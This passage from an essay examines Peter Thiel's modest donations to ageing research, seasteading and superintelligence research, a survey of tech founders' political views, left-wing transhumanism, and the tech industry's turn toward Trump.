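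Wired contrasts Thiel with Larry Page. Page had spoken of setting aside "some safe places" to try out new things, but only Thiel backed floating states. In the magazine's view, Thiel differs from his peers mainly in acting openly on ideas that they treat more cautiously.

### Where the money went

Much of Thiel's fortune came from Facebook. According to Fortune (2014), he paid $500,000 for 10.2% of the company in 2004 and had cashed out more than $1 billion by 2014. His known contributions to the causes in this section are much smaller.

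| Recipient | Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methuselah Foundation | Ageing research | 2006 | $3.5 million pledged |
| Singularity Institute | Safe superintelligence | From 2006 | About $1.6 million in all |
| Seasteading Institute | Settlements at sea | From 2008 | About $1.7 million in all |
| DeepMind | Artificial general intelligence | 2010–11 | About $2 million invested |

The three donations come to about $6.8 million, or less than 1% of Thiel's cash from Facebook. This total leaves out the Thiel Fellowship and his venture capital firm's investments in biotechnology. Cavanaugh (2011) reported that the fellowship would give $100,000 each to 20 people under 20 to leave college and start businesses. Laura Deming, one of the first fellows, later founded a venture fund for companies working on ageing.

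Other people have spent far more on life extension. Sam Altman of OpenAI put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy life. Thiel has also spent more on the politics he wanted to escape. In 2021 and 2022 he gave about $15 million to a group supporting J. D. Vance's Senate campaign, more than twice the total of the three donations.

Even small donations from Thiel could matter to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2006, because few other donors would pay for research on superintelligence. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg approached Thiel after speaking at the institute's 2010 conference, and his firm became one of DeepMind's first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, on a forum that grew up around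 Yudkowsky's writing, describes Thiel as an early funder who has probably not been active in those circles for about a decade.

Thiel's donations to Yudkowsky's institute count against a common view of him. The New Yorker reports Chafkin's view that Thiel created the Valley's ideology of pursuing technology relentlessly, with little regard for its dangers, while his admirers associate him with personal freedom and scientific progress. The institute existed largely because Yudkowsky thought superintelligence could be catastrophic. Someone with no regard for the dangers would probably not have funded it, although Thiel also invested in a company that was trying to build superintelligence.

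### The 2025 interview

In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said he did not know, and added that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes. Clips of the hesitation spread widely.

Thiel also said he wanted radical solutions to humanity's problems. He described the transhumanist ideal as turning the natural body into an immortal one. He thought changing sex was a pathetically small change by comparison, and that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. He said Christianity objects that transhumanism also does not go far enough, because it transforms the body but not the soul.

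Thiel therefore did not say that he wanted humanity to end, but he left unclear how much people could change and still count as the human race. His answer is compatible with the views of both Julian Huxley, who wanted man to remain man, and More, who allowed humans to become something else.

Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* found Thiel thoughtful and nothing in the interview overtly monstrous. But it found it disturbing that a man with so much wealth and influence treated the most serious questions about human existence the way he did. This criticism concerns Thiel's attitude, and it would apply even if he had immediately answered yes to Douthat.

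Thiel also told Douthat that he feared a world government, which might win power by promising to protect people from dangers such as AI and nuclear war. He identifies such a government with the biblical Antichrist. He later gave a talk on the subject to the Académie des sciences morales et politiques in Paris, according to press reports cited in the notes to a review in La Vie des idées (2026). The 2009 essay does not use this religious language, but the fear is consistent with it, since a world government would leave libertarians with nowhere on Earth to escape to.

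## Are these ideas a political project?

A political project is a programme for distributing power and resources, whether or not its supporters call it political. Seasteading clearly qualifies, because its supporters want new governments. Life extension and the Singularity are harder to classify, since someone can hope for a longer life or a smarter machine without having a view about who should govern.

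Benoit called his book a political history, and his case for judging these ideas as politics probably has four steps. They are a reconstruction from the book's framing and from arguments that other French critics make, and none of the wording is his:

1. Very rich people hold these ideas and can act on them.
2. The ideas imply answers to the questions of who should decide and who should benefit.
3. Believers present their choices as technical necessity, as Kurzweil does when he derives the Singularity from a law of progress.
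4. The people whom these choices affect should therefore be able to argue about them democratically.

### How far founders share Thiel's politics

The claim about rich believers could be true of Thiel and false of nearly everyone else in the industry. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed technology founders and chief executives for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They approached 4,245 people chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of the industry, and 691 (16%) replied. They excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, leaving about 603, most of them millionaires. The researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

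In this survey, 75.2% of the founders said they had supported Clinton and 8.8% Trump. Smyrnaios reports these figures as votes, but the founders did not say they had voted, and some of the residents in the sample may not have been citizens. The founders also favoured universal healthcare and higher taxes on the rich, but their views on regulation were close to those of Republican donors.

| Group | Tax the wealthy, regulate business lightly | Tax the wealthy, regulate business tightly | Want a state limited to defence and police |
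|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 60.1% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| Democratic donors | 34.7% | 62.6% | 5.1% |
| Republican donors | 20.9% | 2.8% | 68.4% |
| Democrats in the public | 36.3% | 53.8% | 43.8% |
| Republicans in the public | 34.5% | 28.8% | 62.5% |

Fewer than a quarter of founders wanted the minimal state that libertarian theory calls for, a smaller share than among ordinary Democrats. But 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, 74% wanted unions to lose influence, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis.

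Self-interest may influence founders' views, but it does not explain all of them. To test whether founders were just defending their own companies, Broockman and colleagues asked half of them about Uber's higher fares at busy times and the other half about florists who raise their prices on holidays. Of the founders asked, 93% thought the fares were fair and 96% thought the flower prices were fair, whereas 61% of Democrats in the public thought the florists were unfair. Computer science students at Stanford, most of whom had no company to defend, also leaned towards taxing the wealthy and regulating lightly. 57% of them supported that combination, compared with 39% of biology students.

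None of the survey's policy questions was about enhancement, ageing or superintelligence, so it cannot show how many founders are transhumanists. It does suggest that many people with no interest in living to 150 would sympathise with a call for lighter regulation from a company selling an unapproved treatment for ageing.

### What a few funders can do

Thiel was an outlier in the technology industry when he backed Trump in 2016. According to Brown Political Review's *Rebooting Regulation*, people in technology gave Clinton's campaign $60 for every dollar they gave Trump's, while Thiel gave $1.25 million to support Trump. Smyrnaios puts his gift at $5 million, but the lower figure matches press reports from the time. The presidential race cost about $2.4 billion, so Thiel supplied roughly one dollar in 2,000.

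In 2024 Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump, at least 200 times as much. Silicon Valley has about 35,000 company heads, according to *Silicon Valley, a sociologist in the tech kingdom* (2023), a CNRS News interview with the French sociologist Olivier Alexandre. To match Musk together, they would each have had to give more than $7,000. Much smaller sums can matter in a field with few other donors, as Thiel's donations did at Yudkowsky's institute.

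Wealth gives Democratic donors the same advantage. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $18 million to the Democratic side in 2016, by Smyrnaios's account, about 14 times Thiel's gift to Trump. Smyrnaios argues that the technology elite bypasses democratic processes when it funds causes it cares about, even progressive ones. The survey shows that most founders would probably not have chosen Thiel to act for them, but it does not refute the claim that a few rich believers can act on their ideas.

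### Left-wing transhumanists

Many transhumanists reject Thiel's politics too. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), James Hughes developed a left-wing version of transhumanism called technoprogressivism. Roux (2023), president of the French Transhumanist Association, reports that in internal surveys of the international movement's roughly 2,000 members from around that time, more than 40% identified as technoprogressives and about 20% as libertarians. Most French-speaking transhumanists later sided with Hughes.

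The *Technoprogressive Declaration* (2014), published by IEET, a think tank that Hughes co-founded, calls for everyone to have a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education. The French association signed it. The association's aims, listed in Live Forever Club's *AFT*, are a much longer healthy life, environmental protection and social justice. Someone who worked closely with the association told Inverse that technoprogressives oppose patents on plants and favour open-source innovation, but that the association struggled to win acceptance.

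Transhumanism is political, but it is wrong to call it right-wing. Hughes and Thiel disagree about who should pay for enhancement and who should control it, so a critic needs to ask which version a funder is supporting. The technoprogressives were the majority in an association of 2,000 people, but Thiel had far more money.

Every medical treatment raises questions of cost and access, but much longer lives would also upset institutions that rely on people dying. The United States, for example, taxes large estates at up to 40% when their owners die. A fortune that grows by 5% a year after inflation becomes about 11 times as large in 50 years and 130 times as large in 100. An owner who lived through that whole century would pay no estate tax during it. Giving everyone access to life-extending treatment, as Hughes wants, would not solve this problem, because poor people would live longer but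 still have no fortune to grow.

Superintelligence is a clearer case because, if Good was right about the intelligence explosion, whoever builds the first ultraintelligent machine takes a risk on behalf of everyone else. Some believers also weigh present needs against those of people who do not yet exist. Startup-Book's *Tech giants* summarises Dave Karpf's objection that longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future, makes curing cancer and preventing malaria look like lesser causes. Longtermism has implications for how to distribute resources, but a funder can support both kinds of cause. Moskovitz's philanthropy has paid for both malaria prevention and research on the dangers of AI.

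### Choice and necessity

Smyrnaios connects Silicon Valley's technological determinism with futurologists such as Alvin Toffler, whose books sold widely from the 1970s. Toffler thought that the old conflicts between left and right, or workers and employers, had given way to one between the forces of progress and the forces of the past. In his view, entrepreneurs, engineers and scientists were on the side of progress, while unions, traditional parties and the state held it back. Anyone who accepts this can dismiss opponents of a new technology as out of date without answering their objections.

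Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns can have the same effect. Oddly, the investor Marc Andreessen called in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) for deliberately pushing technology forward to make sure the law came true. If the law depends on deliberate effort, people can also decide to make less of that effort or direct it elsewhere.

This part of the critique does not apply to Thiel, because he rejects determinism and so does not hide a choice behind claims of necessity. Transhumanists and the right are also not the only ones who describe technological change as inevitable. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group opposed to industrial technology, quotes Corinne Narassiguin, a Socialist Party spokeswoman, as saying that if a technological advance is possible, someone will carry it out whether or not societies are ready.

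Narassiguin has a point, since one country's ban does not bind another. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, although most scientists in the field thought it far too early to try. But a Chinese court sent him to prison, and embryo editing has not become routine treatment anywhere. Someone went ahead, as she would have predicted, but governments still strongly influenced what happened next.

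### Motives, evidence and democratic control

A funder's motives do not determine whether a forecast is true or a treatment works. If Thiel paid for a drug for purely political reasons, a controlled trial would still be the way to find out whether it lengthened lives. His motives would matter more for judging his choice of which drugs to test, the price he planned to charge, and his own account of the results.

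The French journalist Thibault Prévost treats these questions together. In *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024), he writes about Silicon Valley figures who announce the end of the world and then raise money. He has also called AI merely a "pseudoscientific screen" in front of an ideological story, as Terouinard (2026) recalls in *Book club : « Technologie du coup d'État » de Thibault Prévost*. The fundraising is a good reason to distrust the sales pitch. But Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is not pseudoscience, whatever its makers say about it. It predicts the shapes of proteins well enough for biologists to use it routinely.

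These ideas seem to call for different degrees of democratic control. A libertarian would argue that nobody should need voters' permission to spend her own money on ageing research or to have her own body frozen. That seems right for cryonics, where the customer bears nearly all the risk. The argument is much less convincing for superintelligence, because a mistake could harm people who never agreed to take the risk. Life extension lies between the two, because the research puts few outsiders at risk but success would force legislatures to rewrite pension and inheritance rules.

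### Other explanations of Silicon Valley

A historian could accept the whole critique and still think transhumanism explains little about Silicon Valley. Cellard and Heuguet give a central role to venture capital, alongside the state contracts that helped build the region. In a chapter of their anthology, Fabien Foureault criticises venture capital for its booms and busts and for neglecting problems such as climate change and affordable healthcare. According to Startup-Book, he also thinks its long-term returns are poor, at 8% at best.

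Venture capital might explain why transhumanist promises are so common. Most start-ups fail, so the few successes have to cover the losses on the rest. If only one investment in 50 succeeds, it must return 50 times its cost for the investor to break even. Investors therefore have reason to prefer a founder who promises to defeat ageing over one who promises a slightly better hip replacement, whether or not anyone involved is a transhumanist.

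In *Tech*, Alexandre (2025) started with the region's working life. He knew nothing about the industry when he began his fieldwork in 2015. In *Jobs, Bezos, Musk, and the Rest*, a review of the French edition, Abélès (2023) emphasises that the entrepreneurs in hoodies are workers who often face fierce competition. In CNRS Le Journal's *Silicon Valley, un sociologue au royaume de la tech*, Alexandre puts about 3,000 people at the top of this world, far above service workers in insecure jobs. He also warns against taking the Valley's stories about itself literally.

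Most people in the Valley presumably worry more about their next job or round of funding than about the Singularity. Alexandre's approach is therefore a better guide to the region as a whole than a history of its most exotic beliefs. But competition between start-ups cannot explain why Thiel gave money to the Seasteading Institute, which was never going to pay him back. A historian also has to look at what very rich people believe to understand what they do with their money once they have made it.

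### Trump's return as a test

The technology industry's alliance with Trump came several years after Benoit's book. Around his return to office in January 2025, Trump chose the investor David Sacks to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency, began loosening regulation of the industry, and hosted the announcement of Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Musk led a drive to cut the federal government. Terouinard reports that Prévost's next book, *Technologie du coup d'État*, is about the young engineers who took hold of federal data.

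These events support the claim that rich people in technology can act on political ideas, but they do not show that the ideas were transhumanist. The best evidence of a direct link is Jim O'Neill, who became deputy health secretary in June 2025. He had run the SENS Research Foundation and sat on the board of the Seasteading Institute.

Other decisions by Trump fit poorly with transhumanism. On his first day back, he ordered the government to recognise only two sexes, fixed at conception, which is hard to reconcile with letting people remake their bodies. His proposed 2026 budget would have cut the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of ageing research, by about 40%. Steve Bannon, his former strategist and still an influential supporter, campaigns against transhumanism.

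Business interests explain the timing better. Nacer (2026), in *Comment le krach post-Covid a poussé les milliardaires tech vers Trump*, argues that many technology workers turned against their employers after the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Liberal politicians then criticised the industry too, and its backers moved towards Trump. This is consistent with Andreessen's reasons for endorsing Trump in 2024. He complained about the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI and about a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains.

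The survey of founders had already found that they disagreed with Democrats over regulation and unions. In Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra used the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for such a group's options, which are to try to change its party from inside ("voice") or to leave and compete from outside ("exit"). Broockman and colleagues thought founders would gain influence among Democrats, but some of the richest people in the industry left the party instead.

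The layoffs cannot explain Thiel's support for Trump, which dates back to 2016. Political ideas probably matter more in his case, though they need not be transhumanist. Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2025) discusses the "Dark Enlightenment", a philosophy associated with the writer Curtis Yarvin that rejects liberal democracy as outdated software. Astrid's *Pour la Silicon Valley, Trump est vu comme une opportunité* traces a reactionary current to the origins of Stanford and counts Thiel, Sacks and Musk among its distant heirs. It treats libertarianism as a separate and more varied current.

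Laurent, in *Contre-révolution californienne*, also looks for the older roots of the industry leaders' allegiance to Trump. Her history begins in 1960s California, according to the summary of her book in Readzis' *La contre-révolution californienne*. In her view, the industry's real source was Ronald Reagan's programme of freer markets and restored hierarchies, not the counterculture. This makes the alliance less surprising, but it doesn't explain the founders' strong support for Clinton in 2016. Perhaps the owners of the largest companies and the founders of small ones never had the same politics.

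Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet went further in *Apocalypse Nerds* (2025), whose subtitle translates as "how the techno-fascists took power". In La Grande Conversation's *L'avenir du technofascisme* (2026), they discuss rival factions within Trumpism and a drive for private sovereignty, in which companies take over powers that once belonged to states. Their interviewer remarked that the National Security Strategy of December 2025, which focuses on Europe's decline, was very different from Silicon Valley's transhumanism. In *La sommation technologique*, Regnauld (2026) is more cautious about the industry, which he does not regard as a single ideological bloc.

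Private sovereignty describes Thiel's path since 2009 better than transhumanism does. In the Cato essay, he wanted to escape from the state. Palantir, the data company he co-founded, now sells software to the American army and immigration authorities, which probably gives him more influence over government than a settlement at sea could.
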